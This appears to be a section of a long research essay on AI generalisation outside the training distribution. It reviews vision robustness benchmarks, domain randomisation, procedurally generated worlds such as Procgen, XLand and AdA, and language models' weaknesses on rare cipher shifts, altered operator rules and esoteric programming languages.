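Current models handle some kinds of blur poorly, which suggests that covering a disturbance in training isn't enough to make a model robust to it. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models from four families (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma) with 49 kinds of disturbance. Mild glass blur, which makes a picture look as though seen through frosted glass, lowered accuracy on a test of visual understanding by about 8 points on average. Enlarging an image in a way that changes its pixels, or stretching it like rubber, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. Mild spatial changes like these often did more damage than changes in colour or brightness that looked much worse. The researchers conclude that the models are good at meaning but easily disrupted by changes in spatial arrangement. This matches a native environment in which most pictures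 are sharp and undistorted, but nobody has counted how often glass blur occurs in these models' training data.

*DistortBench (2026)* tests whether 18 models can identify the distortion in a picture, a different skill from recognising an object despite it. The best model got 61.9%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 51.6%, and the majority vote of a small group of people got 65.7%. The human figure rests on only 233 pictures, and some models that reason at length ran out of space before answering, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Both tests date from spring 2026, so they don't include later models.

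On the hardest questions Lin and colleagues built, most of the ten models were about 20% to 30% less accurate than on ordinary images. Several models overlooked objects that were there, which would be dangerous in a self-driving car. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the hard questions by about 10% for Gemini and two InternVL models. These three models gave fewer false alarms but missed just as many objects. Lin and colleagues attribute the misses to training that concentrates on the main subject of each picture. For example, a wedding photograph may show a handbag in the corner, but its caption probably describes the wedding.

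### What the four views make of the results

Defenders of the view that broad training leaves no native environment can accept the LAION-Natural experiment, because the model got worse when its training data had less variety, which is a reason to train on everything. They can also cite LAION-C, where the best models beat people on distortions that nobody had put in the training data. The large web model is harder for them to explain. It had the skill, the information was in the picture, and its network was big enough, yet it lost over 40 points when the picture became strange. Someone could answer that this model processes an image in one quick pass and that a system with more time would do better. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not do better on average, but they are from 2024.

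The weighting view predicted most of these results. Removing a style lowered accuracy on that style and left the rest unchanged. A share of 8% to 14% gave most of the benefit, and tripling the number of renditions added little, as expected if a distinction only has to be useful enough to be worth learning. The view less easily explains why some accuracy remains when a style has no weight, and why variety helps on unseen styles. It can explain both if photographs and drawings share features, such as outlines, that are worth learning for either. But it would then need a way to identify beforehand which features a new style shares with the old ones.

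The strongest evidence here for the big world view is that Li and colleagues could invent six new conditions. Others could invent more, so no list would be complete. There is little support for the view's other claim, that the agent is too small for its world. In the 2024 experiment, replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point, so even a fairly small CLIP model had the capacity for both.

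Researchers set the task in all these tests, so the results concern skills and tell us almost nothing about goals.

### An experiment that could decide

The studies so far compare one missing style with none, or many styles with few. It would be more informative to measure how performance on a missing style changes as the number of other styles grows. Researchers could choose sketches as the missing style and train models on one, two, four and eight other styles, with the same total number of images and the same objects in each training set. For each number of styles n, they would also train a comparison model in which sketches replace some of the images, and calculate

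R(n) = accuracy on sketches without sketches in training / accuracy on sketches with them

The 2024 results suggest that R is about 0.4 for models trained only on natural images. As other styles are added, R should climb towards 1 if variety teaches general rules, but stay near 0.4 if it only adds cases. If R rose and then levelled off at, say, 0.7, that would mean variety widens a model's native environment without removing it.

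Sketches might resemble one of the other styles, so the researchers should repeat everything with, for example, five missing styles and predict the order of difficulty before training. With four numbers of styles, five missing styles and two models for each combination, they would need 40 training runs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used about 8,000 hours on a single type of graphics processor for some 28 models, so 40 runs with similar models would take around 11,000 hours. Sorting the web's images into nine styles would probably be harder than paying for the computing. The researchers should also repeat a few runs with much larger networks. Otherwise, a defender of broad training could argue that the curve levelled off because the models were too small.

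## Generated worlds: does variety produce agents that cope outside the generator?

CLIP's training images came from the web, so their variety depended on what people had posted. Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning can instead use procedural generation, in which a program builds each training task from random numbers. Almost no two tasks are alike, and the supply never runs out. If any training could leave an agent without a native environment, this seems a good candidate, but people write the program, and the agent never trains on a task the program cannot produce.

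### Varying a simulator until it covers reality

Engineers often train robots in simulation, where practice is inexpensive and nothing breaks. But a robot can come to rely on details that the simulator gets wrong, such as the friction of a table. Domain randomisation varies these details at random during training so that the robot can't rely on any single value. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) hoped that with enough variety the real world would look to the model like "just another variation". They trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. On real images it was accurate to 1.5 cm, even when other objects partly hid the target, and a robot could use it to grasp things in a cluttered scene.

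*Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) outlines the methods that followed. Researchers began to randomise the physics as well as the images, and trained a simulated robot arm to move objects under many conditions. Others used measurements from real robots to adjust the range of simulations. A later method, Automatic Domain Randomization, gradually makes the simulated conditions harder. OpenAI used an approach of this kind to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how training started with a narrow range of conditions and widened it whenever the robot did well at the edges of that range.

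Suppose the friction between a block and a table is 0.37, but the engineers know only that it is between 0.2 and 0.6. A robot that has learned to push the block at every value in that range can also push it at 0.37. But it may fail on an oily table with a friction of 0.05, or with a block that trails a cable if the simulator has no cables.

Engineers usually make sure that the range of simulated conditions includes reality. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), they first build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it, so that the randomised versions cover the variation they expect. A robot that then works in the real world has coped with a case its training was meant to include. Tobin and colleagues' result is better evidence of generalisation, because their simulator produced no realistic textures.

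### How many levels an agent needs

With a generator, researchers can also measure how much variety an agent needs before it copes with new cases from the same source. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) did this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, using Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. In each game, a program sets every level's layout and look, and where and when things appear. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, for 200 million steps each, and tested them on unseen levels.

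In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels even improved the agents' scores on the training levels, probably because easier levels helped them learn the harder ones. Larger networks also did better on new levels.

In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order and restarted from the first whenever they failed. They became competent at the first few levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

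Ten thousand levels is a lot for a game with 15 possible actions and images 64 pixels wide. Even then, closing the gap means only that an agent plays new levels from the same program as well as the levels it trained on.

### Not knowing which world one is in

Training on a limited number of levels causes a problem in reinforcement learning that more careful memorising cannot solve. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, point out that the agent's experience in those levels is consistent with many possible worlds. When the agent enters a new level, it doesn't know which of these worlds it is in, even if it can see everything on the screen. They call this an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden part of the state is which world the agent is in.

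They show that an agent's expected reward on new levels is

E[ J_M(π) | D ]

where π is the agent's way of acting, J_M(π) is the reward it would earn if M were the true world, and D is what it experienced in training. The expectation is an average over all the possible worlds, weighted by how probable each one is given D. Standard methods look instead for the behaviour that earns most in the training levels, and this can be a different behaviour.

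A hypothetical agent trains in simulated banks, where it has to deal with invoices that resemble ones already paid. In some banks these invoices are always duplicates, and in others they are always new orders. A correct decision earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The agent can also phone the supplier first, which deducts 1 point and always reveals whether the invoice is a duplicate.

| Behaviour | Bank where they are duplicates | Bank where they are new orders | Average if both are equally likely |
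|---|---|---|---|
| Reject at once | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Pay at once | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Phone, then decide | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Phoning is never the best choice in a bank the agent knows, so an agent that recognises each training bank by its logo will learn not to phone. In a bank with an unfamiliar logo, it will guess and earn nothing on average. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the best behaviour in a new world may include actions that are not the best in any of the possible worlds, and that the usual behaviour can do worse than the best by any margin.

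They found the same problem in a simple experiment. An agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It could keep guessing until it was right, but lost a point for each wrong guess. In training it learned to get every picture right on the first guess. When it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer. A version that ruled out each wrong answer and tried the next most likely one did equally well in training but better on new pictures.

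More training worlds help because they reduce the uncertainty. In another of their examples, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. Looking through the enclosure windows works 95% of the time in every zoo, while reading the hand-drawn map works every time in the zoos where the robot trained. After training in only a few zoos, the robot will misread many new maps, so it should look through the windows. Once it has trained in enough zoos to read new maps reliably, it should use the map.

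Ghosh and colleagues also tried a remedy. They trained four agents on overlapping samples of levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one that can still take any action at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels in each of four Procgen games, the combined agent beat a standard agent on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard agent, unlike the combined one, got worse on new mazes as training went on and ended up below its random play at the start.

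The formula assumes that the true world comes from the same distribution as the worlds the agent should consider possible, so it guarantees nothing about a world outside that distribution.

### XLand

Stooke and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, tried to make an agent general by generating the games as well as the levels. Their generator, XLand, produces three-dimensional worlds in which players move about, carry objects and pursue goals. Training works as follows:

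1. A program lays out tiles and ramps, scatters objects and places the players. A grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ different landscapes.
2. The program gives each player a goal made up of relations such as near, on, holding and seeing. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while staying out of its opponent's sight. More than 10³⁷ two-player games are possible.
3. It adds the other players, including agents from earlier rounds of training.
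4. The agent tries the proposed task ten times, and so does a player that moves at random. The task goes into training only if the agent seldom scores very high on it, nearly always beats the random player, and the random player scores badly.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's network on the accepted tasks. Several agents train side by side, and now and then a clearly better one replaces a weaker one. The replacement's filter settings change slightly, so the definition of a suitable task also develops.
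6. The next generation of agents begins by imitating the best agent of the last one.

Step 4 is the curriculum, which keeps the agent working on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Without it, the score that agents reached on at least 90% of tasks fell by about 65%. Under the curriculum, the agent also partly determines how much weight each kind of task gets in its training. If it never succeeds at some kind of task, that kind stays out of training until the agent improves by practicing others.

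In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the fifth and last generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks and 200 billion steps.

Stooke and colleagues then tested the agents on 11,746 generated tasks held out of training. The final agent scored on every task that a person could solve. Scoring only required meeting the goal for a single moment in a two-minute game, so this tests whether the agent fails completely, not how well it plays.

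They also made 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The generator could not produce many of these, or would do so only very rarely. The agent averaged 585 out of 900 points on them.

One hand-made world had no ramp to the upper floor, where the agent's target lay. Every generated world had a way up, so the agent could not have met this problem in training. It threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. DeepMind cautions that behaviour like this often looks accidental, though it occurs consistently. In another test, the researchers changed the agent's goal in the middle of a game, which had never happened in training, and it did almost as well as if it had started afresh with the new goal. The agent received that goal as an instruction, which is different from acquiring a goal through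 training.

In another hand-made world, the agent had to build a bridge across a chasm to reach its target, but it fell in and could not get out. No training world contained a place without an exit, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to act as if they could not get trapped. The agents also failed when they had to build several ramps in a row or lead another player to a particular floor.

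### AdA and learning within a task

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained DeepMind's next agent, AdA, in a version of XLand with added rules that make objects react. If a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for example, both may vanish and other objects appear in their place. The program could hide some of the rules, so AdA had to discover them by experiment. It had up to six attempts at each task in training and kept its memory between attempts. Like a language model learning from its prompt, it adapted without any change to its parameters. Potts thought a changing climate had selected for this kind of flexibility in human ancestors.

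The new version allowed more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Bauer and colleagues compared agents whose training tasks came from a pool of 200 million with agents whose pool held 25 billion. The larger pool raised scores on new tasks, mainly those where agents did worst, and it helped a large network more than a small one. Choosing tasks by how much the agent still seemed able to learn from them also worked far better than choosing at random.

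AdA improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with people on 30 hand-made tasks. AdA improved over successive attempts about as fast as the people, although the people complained of a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. Only AdA could solve some of the tasks, probably because they needed very precise movement. People solved some tasks that AdA could not, including Spacer Tool, which requires the player to use one object to move another. Bauer and colleagues describe this as "extremely rare in XLand".

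AdA's training limited how far it could adapt. It stopped improving after about 13 attempts when trained with up to six per task, but kept improving for more than half an hour when trained with up to 24. Demonstrations also helped, even though AdA had never trained with any. But early tests with human demonstrators confirmed that demonstrations could not overcome the limits of its training tasks. This fits Dalla Riva's result that examples in a prompt cannot restore a distinction that training has erased.

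### What a held-out task cannot reveal

The chasm shows a gap that no held-out task from the same generator could expose. In all of XLand's worlds, including the held-out ones, an agent that fell into a hole could get out, so nothing in training rewarded it for distinguishing holes with an exit from holes without one. In Dalla Riva's terms, this distinction had zero weight, and generating another billion worlds with the same program would have left it at zero. The task with the spacer tool is different because the generator did produce situations like it, though very rarely. More tasks from the same mixture might eventually have taught the agent to handle them, and a curriculum that favoured them would probably have done so sooner.

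The number of possible tasks is a poor guide to this kind of gap. XLand's objects came in three colours and four shapes. Adding a fourth colour would have created an immense number of games with hardly any new kind of problem, while a single hole without an exit would have posed a new kind of problem even though it added very few games. Sutton's complaint that a short program generates only a small world seems right here, even for a program with 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

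Still, a world that the generator cannot produce is not always hard. Neither the missing ramp nor the chasm could occur in training, yet the agent coped without the ramp because throwing things, freezing them and climbing slopes all worked as before. As with the water insects and the solar panels, predicting which changes will cause failure requires knowing what the animal or agent relies on.

An agent's failure outside the generator may show only that the task was too hard, not that the agent has a native environment. Extra training helps to distinguish the two. Stooke and colleagues trained their agent for another 30 minutes on each of a selection of hand-made tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum, while an agent trained from scratch reached 9% in the same time. In an easier version of the task of leading another player, the agent went from never scoring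 to succeeding consistently. The network evidently had the capacity to learn that task but lacked the relevant experience.

The hand-made tests are better than the generated ones, but they do not go far outside the generator. They use the same physics, controls and objects, and the people who wrote them also built XLand. A test from an independent source would be stricter.

### Generated environments for language-model agents

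Developers of language models now build training worlds for agents that use software, and they more often test these agents outside the worlds they trained in. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 environments covering everyday situations. Each runs on ordinary program code with a database, so actions have more consistent results than when a language model makes the results up, and the developers can check the database to see whether the agent has done its task. They report that agents trained only in these environments generalised strongly to three benchmarks without training specifically for them.

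The number of environments is small next to XLand's billions of tasks, but the two are not directly comparable, since one environment may contain many tasks and have its own tools. The number is large compared with some other research on language-model agents. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), for instance, uses five, including a web shop, a simulated household and a crafting game based on Minecraft.

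*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes a stricter separation between training and test. A program generates a fictional universe and writes articles about it from templates, with no person or language model involved. Because the program produces the facts, it can also check the answers. For example, if it creates a baker whose sister repairs clocks, it can check an agent's answer about the sister's trade. These universes share no people, places, facts or document style with any real benchmark, but language models trained to search them still became good at searching real sources.

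Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing agents on something the generator could not have produced. The researchers note that they cannot tell from transfer alone how fictional worlds compare with real training data, and they propose using their method alongside other sources.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning greatly improved language-model agents in the environment where they trained but often made them worse in others. The researchers ranked training environments by how well agents trained in each did in the rest. In one comparison, a set of simulated science tasks ranked first, closely followed by Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers attribute the differences to the planning each environment demands. If so, the kind of problem in an environment may matter more than how many versions of it a program can produce.

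Developers have also begun to automate the choice of problems. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model redesigns its own training environment, a grid that several agents must navigate without getting in one another's way. The model can change settings such as the grid's size and the density of obstacles. Training can therefore adapt to the model's weaknesses, but only through settings that someone has provided.

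A learned simulator might escape that restriction, because nobody writes its rules. It is a network that learns from recorded experience to predict what an agent will see next, and the agent then trains inside these predictions. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) tried this with four Procgen games. The researchers trained a simulator on a million recorded steps from 200 levels, then continued training the agent for another million steps on dream-like versions of the games. The simulator can distort and recombine its training data, which may produce situations that the original program never would. But it learned how the games work from those 200 levels, and the researchers tested the agent on further levels from the original program, so the experiment cannot show whether such dreams prepare an agent for anything outside that program.

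Unlike XLand's agents, language models have already trained on trillions of words before they enter a generated world. A model that searches real documents well after practising on fictional ones may understand real documents because of pretraining, and may have learned from the practice only to search more persistently. It could learn that from fictional worlds that don't resemble reality, as long as the same procedure works in both.

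Suppose a developer trains a payments model in 10,000 simulated banks with different names, currencies and amounts. If a resent invoice keeps its number in all of them, comparing numbers will catch every duplicate, and the model will also do perfectly in the next generated bank. It may then fail at a real bank whose suppliers renumber their invoices, even though its pretraining data described such suppliers. To prevent this, it may be enough to make the number unreliable in some of the simulated banks, in whatever way is easiest to program, so that the model learns to check the amount, the order and the date as well. The developer does not have to foresee exactly how real suppliers number their invoices. Tobin and colleagues' random textures seem to have worked in the same way, by making an object's surface useless as a clue to its location.

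## Language models on unfamiliar tasks

Pretraining gives a language model strong expectations about which words usually follow which, and these can pull its answers away from what a task requires. Researchers disagree about whether this effect fades as models grow and as developers train them to reason step by step before answering. If it does, broadly trained models may eventually have no native environment, even if the early ones clearly did. If the effect only becomes harder to detect, they still have one, in the sense that training weighted some situations more heavily than others. Many of the best-known results date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones studied.

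### Predicting mistakes from the training problem

The best-known study is *Embers of Autoregression* by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, a 2023 preprint published in a journal in 2024. Autoregression means predicting the next word from the words before it. McCoy and colleagues argue that if we know which problem a system developed to solve, we can predict where it will go wrong. They compare this to the back strain people get from standing upright with a mammalian body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. Similarly, a model that developed by predicting web text may carry habits from that job into tasks such as sorting a list.

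To look for such habits, they paired common tasks with rare versions that were no more complex. One task was decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on web forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. Both are decoded the same way, except that a shift of 12 means counting one place fewer. GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, decoded at least half of the messages for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% for every other shift.

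The other pairs included:

- sorting words into alphabetical order, or into reverse order, which is about 150 times rarer online
- making an acronym from the first letters of a list of words, or from the second letters
- converting Celsius to Fahrenheit with (9/5)x + 32, or applying the meaningless formula (7/5)x + 31
- writing Pig Latin, in which words end in "-ay", or an invented variant in which they end in "-uv".

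With a few exceptions, the five models in the study did better on the common version.

How likely the answer was also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words, although the cipher was the same. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A system that looks for the most probable output given an input chooses the output that maximises

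P(input | output) × P(output)

A language model's output depends on how well that output accounts for the input and how common it is in general. In a cipher, only one answer accounts for the input, so how common that answer is should not matter. It matters in practice because the model only imprecisely estimates how well an answer accounts for the input.

In one of their examples, the correct sentence was about names that "were chanted", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose the model's estimate of the first factor is 0.6 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", but sentences with "changed" are 20 times more common. The products are then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the model picks the wrong word. If the model decodes more precisely and the estimates are 0.99 and 0.001, the products are 0.99 and 0.02, and it picks the right word. The preference for common sentences is equally strong in both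 cases, but it doesn't change the answer when the decoding is precise.

How common the input was made little difference, except when the models had to give a public figure's date of birth. A model can't work out a date of birth from a name, so it lacks the information if the date wasn't in its training data.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models cannot do them. They mostly asked for answers without written reasoning, and left the effects of post-training for later work. They also expected a model that could run code to do well on these tasks, and this has proved important.

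### What training for reasoning changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long chain of thought. Within weeks, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The o1 preview did much better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of tasks, where it often did as well as on the common variants.

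The equal scores were partly a ceiling effect. On a harder sorting task that used only words beginning with "i", o1 did clearly better at alphabetical than at reverse order. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better with 13 when it was not. Its deciphering accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. This 45-point gap was wider than GPT-4's 38-point gap, though o1 was far more accurate at both ends.

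Users could not read o1's reasoning, but OpenAI reported how many tokens it took. o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. It also tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely. Extra reasoning can therefore compensate for unfamiliarity. A bank that looks only at accuracy would not notice the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks until it capped the amount of reasoning to save money.

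Suresh and colleagues added typing errors to exam questions, which allows a rough comparison between models of different strength. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell by about 7 points for GPT-4o mini (from 82.1% to 74.9%), 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5 for the reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano. By that measure, the stronger models were more robust. But they also made fewer mistakes without typos, and the typos increased each model's mistakes by a similar proportion (47% for Llama, 41% for GPT-4o mini and 55% for GPT-5-thinking-nano).

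### Rules that contradict the training text

A rule can be unfamiliar to a model because it is rare or because it contradicts the training text. Researchers can test the second case by stating a new rule in the prompt and checking whether the model applies it. For example, if addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used problems with altered rules, including a changed order of operations, to test two small models trained by reinforcement learning. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. When the order of operations changed, the model ignored the new rule and calculated in the usual way.

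Small models may simply be poor at following instructions. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on a small programming language that resembles C. The prompt contained the complete rules of the language, and the model had to predict what a program would do. In one condition the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "*" meant division. In another they replaced the symbols with characters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script.

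The best models predicted the final values of a program's variables with up to 90% accuracy when the programming language followed its usual rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed and the programs grew more complex. Both changes contributed to the drop. The programs written by people had a median of 19 lines, while the randomly generated ones had about 800, and a model can lose track of 800 lines in any language.

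The unfamiliar script also took models several tokens per symbol to read, which nearly doubled the length of the programs. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) therefore used symbols that take one token each. It also set an easier task, in which the model only had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error, such as division by zero, and name the broken rule if there was an error. With the symbols swapped, "i * n" is an error when n is zero and "i / n" is not. The models still relied on the symbols' usual meanings, and again did worse as the programs became more complex. But the paper tested only open-source models, so its results may not hold for the best commercial ones.

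One defence of broad training is that a model can make up for a gap in its experience by following a stated rule. The tests with altered symbols suggest that this ability weakens when the rule conflicts with an old habit. A model might have more trouble with a note that a bank's ledger marks outgoing money with a plus sign than with a note that a supplier renumbers its invoices, because it would have to override the usual reading of the plus sign on every line.

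Working out a rule that nobody has stated may be harder still. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack with hidden special rules added. Most models found more than 90% of the normal rules. In chess, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which answer without long reasoning, identified one of the special rules 55% to 65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models did so less than 25% of the time. The researchers suspected that the long reasoning introduced false assumptions. Reasoning models have since become much better at games with unstated rules, so the finding is probably weak evidence about the best models of autumn 2026.

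A test can also keep a game's rules and make only the situation unfamiliar. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested language models on positions with randomly placed pieces, unlike any from human games. The models' moves became much worse, and many more of them were illegal. The difficulty of random positions could explain the worse moves, but it is a weaker explanation for the illegal ones, because a bishop moves along diagonals wherever it stands. The models seem to have relied on familiar patterns even to determine which moves were legal.

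### Rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested how well models program in rare languages, without changing any language's rules. It asked five strong models to solve 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting the primes up to a limit, in languages that people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the rare languages, even with the documentation in the prompt.

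Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Examples help more when a language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. This fits Dalla Riva's result on the limits of examples in a prompt.

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems in four of the languages. This time each model worked as an agent with a folder of files, could run its programs any number of times, and could submit each solution up to three times for hidden tests. GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting had previously solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any language, but now averaged 99.7%. Anthropic's Claude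 Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

The agents' logs include an early Brainfuck problem on which Opus first wrote the program by hand, in 1,884 characters, and failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all of them. In Python, the agent could name memory cells and reuse working parts, while in raw Brainfuck it had to keep track of everything itself. When Sharma and colleagues forbade programs that generate Brainfuck, Opus's score dropped from 64 to 27 of the 80 problems and GPT-5.4's from 79 to 29. Generators written in JavaScript worked about as well as those in Python, while those in Rust worked somewhat worse, but only for Opus.

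The agents succeeded largely by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This is real adaptation, and nobody had told them to do it. But it depended on two things the agents did not create, an interpreter that immediately showed whether a program worked and a familiar language in which to write the generator. A payments agent, by contrast, can seldom test a payment before making it.

The result is evidence against treating the 11% as a limit of language models, and against the idea that rarity caused the failures. Sharma and Chopra estimated a language's rarity by counting the public GitHub repositories tagged with its name, of which Python has 684,596.

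| Language | Tagged GitHub collections | Best score, at most five rounds of feedback | Mean of six agents with a workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 35% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 84% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 48% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 48% |

Brainfuck is the least rare of these four languages, but it was the hardest for the agents. Whitespace, which no model could write in the earlier study, was the easiest. Sharma and Chopra attribute the different kinds of error to scarcity, saying that models fail at grammar in the rarest languages and at logic in the less rare ones. But they count Befunge-98 among the less rare languages and Whitespace among the rarest, although Befunge-98 has fewer collections. The counts are only a rough guide to training data, since people also discuss Brainfuck in articles and forums. Even so, once a language is rare enough, its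 design seems to matter more than its rarity.

The six agents' average scores on the rare languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular test made of repairs to real Python projects, the same six scored between 73.0% and 79.6%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 trailed GPT-5.4 by less than two points on SWE-bench and by 88 points on the rare languages. This may be partly because SWE-bench had become too easy to separate good models, but Chemla and Nefdt's idea of selection by benchmark would also predict the pattern. Defending the no-boundary view's prediction about equally able models now requires a measure of ability other than SWE-bench.

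### Rarity, difficulty and missing information

A model may fail on an unfamiliar task for at least three reasons. The task may be rare in the training data, so that the model has the necessary knowledge but applies it unreliably. The task may be difficult in itself, as writing an 800-line program would be in any language. Or the model may lack a fact, such as a person's date of birth.

Most of the tests above don't separate these reasons. The paired ciphers come closest to isolating rarity, because a shift of 12 is as easy as a shift of 13 and the prompt explains both. In the swapped-symbol test, missing information and length cannot explain the drop, because the prompt gives the rules and the program's length is unchanged, but the model also has to suppress a habit. The tests in rare languages mix rarity with difficulty.

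Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone could not have caused the low scores they report, since AI systems had already proved new mathematical results. They cite, among other examples, a study by Feng and colleagues in which an agent based on Google's Gemini settled 13 of 700 conjectures marked as open. But that is less than 2%, lower than most of the best scores on the rare languages. Hard problems can evidently produce very low scores even in plain English and ordinary mathematics.

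Sharma and colleagues also tested what the weaker agents lacked. They first gave them written advice to build a generator, reuse its parts, and test before submitting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without the advice. When they added a small library of Python code for building generators, without any solutions, Sonnet solved 64, the same as Opus. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. Sonnet therefore had the idea and could use the tool, but had not managed to build it. Allowing more test runs helped only the agents that could already use the feedback. Opus improved, while Haiku stayed near the bottom.

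To identify the cause of a failure, researchers would have to control what a model sees in training. Sharma and Chopra suggest inventing a miniature language and varying how often it appears in the training data. A complete version of the experiment could use two such languages, Red and Blue, that are identical except for their symbols, so that every Red program has a Blue counterpart of the same length and difficulty. One model's pretraining data would include 100,000 Red programs and 100 Blue ones, and another's would include the reverse, in case one set of symbols is easier. Researchers would then test both models in both languages, on short and long programs, with and without the full documentation in the prompt.

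| Reason for failure | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Rarity | Each model does worse in the language it saw less, even with the documentation |
| Difficulty | Scores in both languages fall together as programs get longer |
| Missing information | The gap between the languages closes when the prompt includes the documentation |

Suppose a model scores 95% in Red and 60% in Blue without documentation, but 95% in Red and 90% in Blue with it. Missing information accounts for 30 of the 35 points, and rarity for the remaining five. If that remaining gap were close to zero on short programs but 20 points on long ones, rarity would matter mainly when the task is already hard. The results for o1 suggest this, since its advantage on common versions reappeared when the tasks became harder.

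NVIDIA's legal experiment shows that such a study is feasible, because the company measured the effect of adding material at the end of a long pretraining run. The researchers should repeat the test with an interpreter available. If the gap then disappears, rarity would still affect the network itself, but it would matter little to anyone whose agent can check its work.

### Games without instructions

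Another approach is to build tests that are new by design. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. The system takes an action, sees how the grid changes and has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. The foundation tests companies' models on games it has not published.

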